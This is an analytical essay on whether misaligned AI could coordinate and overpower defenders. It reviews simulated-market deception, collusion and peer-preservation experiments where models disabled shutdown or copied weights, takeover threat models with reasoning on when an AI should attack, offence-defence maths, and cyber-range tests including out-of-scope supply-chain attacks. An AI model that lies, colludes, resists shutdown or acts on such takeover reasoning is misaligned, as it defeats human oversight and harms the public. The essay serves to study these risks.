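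More honest models have also won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in this result, but Andon Labs later wrote that the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five further Arena runs, in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price cartels. It finished behind GPT-5.5, which never joined a cartel, and Claude Opus 4.8, which did.

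In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones. The balances below come from runs in which each model worked alone, but Andon Labs observed some of the conduct in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
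| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers and joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The most and least profitable models in this group were both fairly honest, so the ranking doesn't clearly show that cheating increases profit. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. But all three models lied to suppliers and none colluded, so those games don't show how an honest competitor would have done.

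The models differ in much more than honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model apart from some price-fixing, but it earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Honesty probably wasn't the main reason, since Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine nearly empty and overpriced its Coke. It also negotiated worse, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, though lying might have helped it get lower ones.

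Individual lies can save a model money. Opus 5.5 was buying sodas for $1.35 each but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price, which was 26 per cent lower than the real one. To find out how much lying adds to profits over a year, researchers would have to run the same model many times with and without permission to lie.

Dishonest behaviour could also spread because it comes with a good, cheap model. Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year costs $810, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, and these fees reduce Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. A company comparing the two would have little financial reason to prefer Astra, the honest model, and might choose Sol without knowing that it lies.

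#### Broken agreements and expected punishment

Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., reports on a July contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepts such complaints but never acts on them. Altogether, Opus broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

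Sol's trick gave it an advantage for about a day, because competitors could see its prices and respond. Lies about competing quotes can work for much longer, because a supplier can't see what another supplier really charged. Neither kind of cheating was officially punished.

Models' expectations about punishment also seem to affect their behaviour. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed to fear the consequences rather than object on principle. Fable 5 fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an action rather than on how much harm the action would do. If that is right, better detection would prevent some misconduct even before it affected which models companies buy. But such a model might misbehave whenever it expected nobody to be watching.

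These results come from few runs, and the models often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers see the test as a source of individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current AI models do.

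### Games of trust

Cooperation can be profitable when people deal with each other repeatedly, even if no court enforces their agreements. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 points and the other gets none. In a single round, a player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

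Suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another one, and that each player stops cooperating for good once the other defects. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − d) points in total, while one who defects from the start can expect 4 + d/(1 − d). With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if d is 1/3 or more.

The study has open-weight models play 100 rounds, either against the same opponent or against changing ones whose past behaviour they don't know. The comparison is useful because a player can't reward or punish an opponent whose history is unknown. However, the study prompts the models to play as humans with limited ability to calculate, so they may behave differently from agents that a company has told to maximise profit.

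How much a model cooperates also seems to depend on who made it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers and generations have become alike in competitive reasoning but differ in how much they cooperate. *Not a Monolith* (2026) finds similar differences among models from Chinese developers. If skill at competing doesn't determine how cooperative a model is, developers may be able to make capable models that cooperate.

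*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe in which players negotiate before revealing their moves simultaneously. The models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend someone or stay neutral, and they were most likely to betray their immediate neighbours. Most of the opponents were small models, and stronger ones might have punished betrayal more effectively.

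Diplomacy is also a poor model of a market, because players compete for a fixed territory, the game ends, and everyone knows that the rules allow lying. Nor does frequent betrayal show that betrayal helps players win. That would require comparing the win rates of players who keep their promises and players who don't. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, tested for a trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour in text adventure games, but the models tested are long out of date.

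### When reputation and liability favour honest systems

One reply to Hendrycks is that customers remember who cheated them, business partners talk to each other, and courts award damages. These raise p and c, so a reliable AI may earn more in the long run than one that cheats whenever it can.

Market pressure against lying works best when the victim is the customer and soon finds out. Someone who orders a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one can send it back and warn others, but a voter who believes a false campaign statement may never learn the truth. El and Zou point out that disinformation usually harms the public, while the organisations that spread it face consequences only if somebody holds them legally liable. Satisfied customers can even make the problem worse, since the members of a price cartel may be happy with an AI that helps them collude.

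AI developers may have more to lose from dishonesty than most companies, because all copies of a model share its reputation. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being caught in a serious lie in a given month. The probability that at least one is caught that month is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If customers then stop using the model, the developer loses far more than a company that has to dismiss one dishonest employee.

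However, a company can't lose more than everything it has. If cheating brings in 6 per cent a month, even a penalty that bankrupts the company won't make cheating unprofitable unless the monthly chance of detection is at least 6 per cent. Penalties might also leave the most skilful cheats in the market. With a penalty of 50 per cent, companies that are caught cheating in 15 per cent of months fall behind honest ones, but more skilful cheats that are caught in only 5 per cent of months gain 3.5 per cent a month on honest companies. Liability therefore protects the public only if detection improves along with the models' ability to deceive.

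Hendrycks considers the reply and thinks it will eventually fail, because an AI has reason to return favours and protect its reputation only while people have something to offer it. He notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens because they gain so little from it. Very capable AI systems might build trust among themselves and leave people out.

This objection is stronger against relying on reputation for decades than against relying on it now. In today's markets, an AI doesn't need to care about its reputation, because the company that sells it does. The company can lose customers and its managers can face lawsuits, so they have a reason to make the AI behave well. That reason disappears if the AI escapes their control or its owners no longer depend on customers.

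A good reputation is also weak evidence of an AI's aims. A misaligned AI that wants more power later has a strong reason to be reliable while people are deciding how much power to give it. Markets can therefore favour honest behaviour for years without favouring aligned AI over misaligned AI that temporarily behaves honestly.

The experiments bear even less directly on an AI that has already escaped. Their models deceived others in a simulation while pursuing a goal that researchers had given them, so the results concern the behaviour that training and buyers reward. An uncontrolled AI isn't trying to keep customers or satisfy its developer. Defenders would delete it whether or not it had committed fraud, so it faces almost no extra penalty for cheating, and it can change its name after each crime. But a new name has no reputation, which makes it hard to borrow money, win long contracts or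 persuade partners to act first. This gives the AI another reason to prefer theft to lawful work.

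## Whether misaligned AIs could coordinate better than their opponents

An uncontrolled AI without a reputation may struggle to find partners among strangers, but it could work with copies of itself. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes would endanger humanity only if they acted together, and many other pessimistic arguments assume that AI systems would cooperate more smoothly than people. But people would have AI systems on their side too, so coordination favours misaligned AI only if it can coordinate better than aligned AI.

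### What helps AI systems act together

Copies of one model have the same abilities and habits, so each can predict the others from what it would do in their place. Game theorists call the strictest version of this idea program equilibrium. If programs can read each other's code before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. AI copies could compare their weights, but matching weights would be weaker evidence of how a copy will act, because a model's instructions and memory also affect what it does.

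Aligned AIs can also coordinate with copies of themselves. A company running 100,000 copies of an aligned model has far more than a misaligned AI could run on a few stolen servers.

AIs can easily agree on a goal that is easy to state. Two AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible have nothing to negotiate, while two aligned AIs may serve people who want different things. But misaligned AIs don't necessarily share a goal, since one might want paperclips and another staples. Wei Dai has suggested that such systems could merge their goals. They could build a successor that maximises wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how much each AI likes an outcome and w reflects their bargaining power. Present-day models don't contain formulas like U₁ and U₂, so nobody knows how they would write down the sum.

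All AI systems can exchange messages much faster than people. Misaligned ones usually have to hide their messages, while aligned ones can communicate openly, although OpenAI's agents managed to share an unapproved message board during the July 2026 break-in. But aligned AIs that work for competing companies may not be allowed to share what they know with each other.

An AI that could read another AI's inner workings might be able to check whether the other meant to keep an agreement, instead of relying on its reputation. But an escaped AI would rarely have the weights and records of an AI it didn't know, while developers already have those of their own models.

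### Whether trust between AIs would also help their overseers

One reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that every method he had seen for AIs to trust each other would also help people oversee them. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The reader asked whether he could then pretend to be an AI and ask about their plans, and whether overseers could read the mailboxes. Similarly, if one AI could examine another's weights to check its intentions, the developer could run the same check. If this is right, people could easily find out which AIs are misaligned in any world where AIs can easily trust each other.

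Karnofsky replied that people shouldn't take powerful oversight methods for granted. He also said he would be extremely nervous if the main argument against expecting a catastrophe was that hostile AIs would fail to coordinate. The reader answered that his own point didn't depend on oversight being easy, only on the two problems being linked.

Another reader thought that an AI much smarter than the inspection tools would outmanoeuvre them. Someone else asked why people wouldn't use the same advances in AI to improve the tools. They could, but if only an AI can understand another AI's workings, people need an aligned AI to do the inspecting. People also have to use the tools, which a company in a hurry might not do.

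Copies of an AI are the hardest case for the trust argument. Each copy can reason that the others will reach the same decision, so they may not need to exchange anything that overseers could intercept. Developers could exploit this similarity by putting one copy in a staged situation and watching what it does, but only if the copy can't tell that the situation is staged.

The argument works better against plots that need outside recruits. Suppose an AI has to approach 20 systems from other developers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Overseers posing as recruits would lower that chance further.

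### Copies with a shared goal and copies that want things for themselves

If two copies of a model both want the world to contain more paperclips, neither has a reason to care which of them makes the paperclips. But if each copy wants its own reward counter to show the highest possible number, they become rivals as soon as they need the same server. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because "my counter" refers to a different counter for each copy, even though their weights are identical.

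In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano considered an AI that would value controlling its own computer for just 30 seconds. Such systems would cause small, strange failures in different places that people could learn from. He worried that if developers simply trained the systems not to misbehave in these ways, the systems might learn that small attempts fail and that only a very large one is worth making.

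Copies with indexical preferences could still cooperate for a while. If each expects a takeover to leave it in control of its own counter, they all have a reason to help and can leave any conflict between them until afterwards. Aligned copies have a similar weakness, because a copy that works for one company may have to compete with a copy that works for another.

### Experiments on cooperation

Identical models often cooperate badly even when they have the same instructions and lose nothing by helping each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a 20-round game. Each copy needed information held by others to complete its tasks. Agents could send information without penalty and keep their own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Players that always asked for the information they needed, always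 answered requests and immediately submitted finished work completed about 204 tasks.

The researchers also automated parts of the game to find out where the models failed. In one version, the software sent every necessary request, so the models mainly had to answer. In another, it answered every request, so the models only had to ask and submit their work. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the perfect players' total.

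| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Yadav and colleagues concluded that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the game but withheld information. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. The evidence for withholding is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 94.6 per cent of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse when the requests became automatic. It may have struggled with the number of requests. Across the eight models tested, general ability didn't predict how well the copies worked together.

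Copies of a model are better at doing the same thing than at dividing up different jobs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in single-round games without communication, after telling each copy that the other players were running the same model. A score of 1 was the best joint result, 0 matched a standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate, and −1 was the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best result in five of seven kinds of two-player game. But when the players needed to choose different actions, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, because both copies tended to choose the same one.

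Random choices would not help a large group much. If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, they have about a 0.04 per cent chance (10!/10^10) of covering all ten. An AI could solve this by numbering its copies before they separate, but that requires planning, and the plan may go wrong if defenders delete some copies. In Sinishaw and colleagues' games between teams with three possible actions, nearly all the open-weight models did worse than the benchmark. The researchers left the two large commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, and those might have done better.

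Agents from different developers may also lack shared conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on nine problems that required them to coordinate without such conventions. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any signal it chose would be arbitrary, chose one anyway to avoid a penalty, and decided that this signal was the natural choice. More capable models and longer reasoning didn't reliably improve the results.

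Similar models can hinder each other when resources are scarce. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models sometimes produced worse results for the group when resources were limited. If many escaped AIs conclude that the same cloud company has the weakest checks, they will compete for its chips and attract attention there.

Even agents that can talk to each other often gain little from working together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes how Cemri and colleagues analyzed seven systems for coordinating agents on more than 200 tasks. Teams often did little better than a single agent. Some agents misunderstood their roles or failed to pass on information, and others stopped before the work was done. Misaligned agents would have to overcome the same problems while hiding from monitors.

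### Collusion and protecting other models

Models seem willing to collude when offered the means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a private channel or secret strategic hints in two four-player games. They told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to choose a partner, and both got the tool only if the partner also agreed.

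Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer used neutral wording and did not mention the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and Claude accepted it every time. The instruction to maximise points only partly explained why models accepted. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted hints 14 per cent of the time, down from 100, but still always accepted the channel, and the open-weight models accepted as often as before.

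A single unwilling partner could prevent most of these alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude for 97 per cent of the hints it accepted, and Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. However, Claude only had to refuse, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have reported GPT-4.1 or worked to stop an alliance between two other models. The researchers also supplied the tools, so the models didn't have to invent a conspiracy or find a way to keep it secret.

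Other experiments suggest that some models will protect another AI without being asked. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes how researchers at two University of California campuses gave models jobs such as grading another AI or managing the files that held its weights. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other AI, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights to a different server in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse to do the job.

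The models also protected themselves more when they knew about another AI. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31 per cent of trials with a peer present, compared with 1 per cent without one. The paper *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested protected peers to some extent, even when the peer had been uncooperative.

Nobody knows why the models behaved this way. According to Fortune, the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity", but they may also have been role-playing or following patterns in their training data. Kahn notes that Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the new research, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

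Whatever the cause, this behaviour could help a rogue AI that shares no goal with the models protecting it. A defensive AI might refuse to delete the rogue, or secretly save a copy of it. But some of the peers in these experiments faced shutdown only for scoring badly. Models might be less protective of an AI that had attacked people, and defenders could test this before relying on those models.

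### When many systems fail together

In his talk, Christiano described the route to a takeover he considered most likely. In this scenario, AI systems run factories, data centres and investment firms, and people rely on other AI systems to catch those systems' mistakes. If one system misbehaves, the others oppose it or alert people. The danger comes when most of the advanced systems have the same flaw, including the ones meant to enforce the rules.

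Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 10, continued good behaviour at 4 and a failed attempt at 0. It does better by joining an attempt if it thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If it expects other systems to stay loyal, the chance is close to zero, so it behaves. If it expects them to join, the chance may be close to 100 per cent, so it joins too. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as in a coup.

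AI systems could therefore behave well for years and then, within a short time, stop doing so. Christiano thought that a war might trigger this by making it harder for people to respond, or that a few strange failures might convince other systems that people were losing control. The fewer systems a takeover requires, the less stable the peaceful situation is. He put the probability of such outcomes in the tens of per cent, and expected that if the underlying problems were real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of them beforehand.

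Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced systems will probably either all be aligned or all be misaligned. He expected developers to copy each other's methods, even ones with known safety problems, and thought adapting a very general system to a particular task would rarely change whether it was aligned. If he is right, an aligned majority would rarely face a misaligned minority.

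If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of producing misaligned systems, and these chances are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does so but only a 0.001 per cent chance that all five do. If their systems all have the same flaws, both chances are 10 per cent. Similar training therefore makes it less likely that defenders will face a misaligned AI, but much more likely that they will have no aligned AI to help them. Even a 2 per cent chance of a flaw common to all five would make the chance of all five producing misaligned systems about 2,000 times as high as it is when the chances are independent.

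Similarity between AIs could also remove a reason to attack early. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 40 per cent chance next year, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting gives it only a 4 per cent chance, so it should act now, even though it will probably fail. If its replacement will have the same goal, it loses nothing by being replaced and can wait. Hubinger therefore expected fewer failed attempts that would warn people. This applies only if the AIs share a goal, because an AI that wants to ensure its own survival would still lose by being replaced.

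One reader objected that alignment depends on the data developers use to adapt a system, which differs between tasks. He also asked why misaligned systems would all have the same goal, and pointed out that people are very alike and still fail to cooperate. An AI might deceive the head of a company to get money long before it could take over, which would warn people.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. All eight models in the peer-preservation experiments, which came from six developers, had the same worrying tendency. But Claude refused unfair tools that GPT-4.1 accepted, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, differed in honesty when running simulated shops. People can also retrain open-weight models to behave badly, so some misaligned systems will probably exist even if the leading ones are aligned. Defenders would benefit from monitors that differ from the systems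 they watch, provided the monitors are good enough to notice an attack.

### Companies and governments in a crisis

Defenders have to coordinate people as well as AI systems. A company that discovers that an AI has escaped may hesitate to tell its rivals because it fears lawsuits or losing customers. Cooperation is easier when the company only has to reveal a fixable flaw, as OpenAI did with the one in Brotli.

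Governments would find it harder to agree on shutting down data centres. A government that shuts down alone loses economic and military capacity to its rivals, and the AI may survive abroad anyway. If a joint shutdown is worth 10 to each of two governments, carrying on is worth 4 and shutting down alone is worth nothing, each should shut down only if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do so. The misaligned AIs above faced the same calculation. But unlike AIs planning a takeover, governments can negotiate openly.

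The United States and China have begun setting up a way to discuss such emergencies. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The channel would help only if officials answered quickly and believed each other. A government whose networks are under attack from the other country may doubt that an AI nobody controls is responsible. The officials in RAND's exercise had trouble working out who had attacked even their own country.

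Agreement may also come too late. In another exercise, held in Washington and based on *AI 2027*, the players did arrange an international shutdown. One participant recalled that it took them a few months to shut everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it. As with RAND's exercise, this isn't evidence that such an escape is likely.

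An AI that escapes alone can act without negotiating an agreement, so it has an advantage over governments in the first hours. A takeover by systems from several developers would require more agreement, unless the systems already had the same goal.

### Trade, avoidance and rivalry

Some people expect misaligned AIs to trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because animals and human groups with conflicting aims often do this. Humans protect bees for their pollination, mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Rival gangs often divide up territory when fighting would leave them worse off.

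Greater ability doesn't obviously change this. Suppose an AI would need E units of resources to eliminate humans, or a units each year to avoid them. If the AI discounts future resource use at a rate d, avoiding humans forever is equivalent to using a/d units now, so elimination takes less only if E is less than a/d. Doubling the AI's capability might halve both E and a, which would leave the comparison unchanged.

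But its ability might not reduce both burdens equally. Humans, unlike jellyfish, could build another AI to compete with it, so an AI that left them alone might have to watch them indefinitely. Trade also depends on humans having something to offer, and they will have less as robots take over running power stations and making chips. The number of peaceful relationships between species is also a poor guide, since most species don't compete with humans for anything important. Those that need the same land, including many rainforest animals, have often done badly even though nobody set out to eliminate them.

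Trade could also help misaligned AIs join forces. One that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could agree to share the world's metal if each expected to get more from the deal than it would under human control. Their agreement might break down later, but people would have little protection in the meantime.

Rivalry between misaligned AIs gives defenders better opportunities. An AI that fears that another will act first may attack before it is ready, and one that hopes to gain people's trust may report a competitor. Defenders could encourage such reports by rewarding useful ones, though they would have to check for false accusations. In the peer-preservation results, models protected even peers that had treated them badly, which is a reason not to count on AIs to report each other.

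Peaceful trade would reduce the risk of disaster more than it would limit misaligned AI's growth, because an AI can honour every contract and still accumulate wealth faster than people by saving a larger share of its income.

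## Attack and defence in computing, biology, persuasion and physical force

Defenders with more resources and good coordination can still lose if an attack costs far less than the protection against it. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. It differs between fields, so an uncontrolled AI that could do little against well-maintained computers might still find a cheap attack in biology or persuasion.

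### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why the balance between attack and defence often changes as both sides spend more. Military writers have often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million should beat $2 million. But a wall along half of a border does little good, because an invader can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France left its border with Belgium outside the Maginot Line, probably in part to save money, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

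Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender have put in enough effort to find. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect this many usable ones:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

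Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can expect 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

The defender can be at a large disadvantage in the middle of this range. A defender who has found 50 of the 100 flaws has used 50 units of effort, but an attacker needs only 2 units on average to find a usable one. Once the defender has found 99, the attacker needs 100 units.

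Even a very large majority can have this problem. Suppose defenders put in 99 times as much effort as a misaligned AI, as in Christiano's example, and the software they need to protect has 10,000 flaws. When the defenders have found half of the flaws, the AI has found about 50, and it can still use the 25 or so that the defenders have missed. The AI has no usable flaws left only when the defenders have found nearly all of them.

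The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides search with the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who search first. New code helps attackers by adding flaws. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to increase both the amount and the complexity of software that needs protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defence gains the advantage only if companies pay for it. A small firm that spends nothing on security does not benefit from the long-run result.

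Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold. The first is that fully protecting a route of attack stops nearly every attack along it. The second is that a defender who spends enough can fully protect every route, and the third is that a defender who spends less leaves some routes open. The fourth is that an attacker can achieve something with one open route but nothing without any. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested these conditions on missiles and drones but left pathogens and the deception of employees to later work.

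Some critics reject the idea that a technology inherently favours attack or defence. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a technology's effects depend mostly on politics, and that a defensive technology such as missile defence can be very destabilising. This criticism is strongest for states that deter each other. But an escaped AI could exploit a flaw in a hospital's software whatever governments had agreed, and the post itself says its lessons don't fully apply to AI and biotechnology.

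### One breach or several layers

An attacker with several routes needs only one to work. Suppose an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe through computing, biology, persuasion, armed force or the food supply, and the defences in each field independently have a 95 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. If the 95 per cent applies to a single year, the chance that all five hold for ten years is about 8 per cent.

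This weakest-link calculation fits attacks that people can't recover from, such as the release of a very deadly pathogen that nobody can contain. It is too pessimistic when defenders can recover from a single failure, as a company does when it restores files lost to a hacker from backups.

Within one field, an attacker often has to get past several defences in a row. An intruder in a company's network may need to steal a password, reach an administrator's account, avoid the monitoring and then destroy the backups. If it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each step it reaches, its chance of completing all four is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 per cent. If five fields each had four such defences and each faced one attack, the chance that all five would survive is about 96 per cent.

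Failures that occur together affect the two calculations very differently. If the defences in all five fields fail at the same times, the chance that they all hold rises from 77 to 95 per cent. If the failures never coincide, it falls only to 75 per cent. But if an attacker that gets past one of the four layers always gets past the others, four layers protect no better than one, and the attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent. This could happen if the same AI model guarded every layer and an attacker knew how to fool it.

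Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely. An AI that can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.8 per cent chance, succeeds at least once with probability 56 per cent. Defenders can prevent this if they notice the early failed attempts and block the attacker. Lohn had called layers promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers in his earlier brief. He later argued that layered defence breaks down against attackers that adapt and operate on a large scale, according to *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the research centre where he works. Both claims can be true, since layers help most when each one works differently and defenders learn from failed attempts.

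### Computing

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its 2026 results show how quickly models have improved, but nobody was defending the networks during the tests.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
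| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The network lacked the security software and staff that a real company might have, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Cooling Tower, a range about industrial machinery, was also undefended. In both ranges the models started with access to the network, so the tests don't show how they would have got in.

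Zero Energy, whose results UK AISI published in December 2026, is a much harder test. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The designers didn't plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had no passwords and received only an objective, which amounted to taking administrative control of the research network. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools.

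Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an AI with the $100,000 a month imagined earlier could afford nearly 600 such attacks a month. An escaped AI would need its own copy of a model that good, because it couldn't buy the attacks from OpenAI, which monitors its customers and has safeguards on its public models that UK AISI switched off for the test.

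Several features of Zero Energy made the models' task easier. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. One of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and, unlike them, had no cloud services. On the other hand, it had none of the old, neglected equipment that real companies accumulate. UK AISI also thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

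The most important gap for the question of defence is that no person or AI was there to respond to alerts from the automatic security software running on the machines. The fastest run took more than five hours, which is ample time for a security team to respond if it notices the intruder within the first hour and has permission to act. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

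#### Attacks through trusted software

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Supposedly separate defences can then fail together, because one successful attack can get past the outer defences of thousands of companies that trust the same supplier.

UK AISI tested for this in simulations of past incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems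 were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It was automatically told to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply probably came from a machine. A company could remove this excuse by having its automated replies refuse permission by default.

The model's safeguards were off, and it may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. UK AISI nevertheless thinks a model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and its *Incident Report* describes one of its own tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The simulations provide more evidence about what a model might do, and how often, than about whether alert developers would catch it.

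#### Finding and repairing flaws in time

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, says that hackers have traditionally had the advantage because defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Lohn is less sure that this will decide whether AI favours attack or defence in computing. He concludes that the question has no single answer, because attackers and defenders have many different goals.

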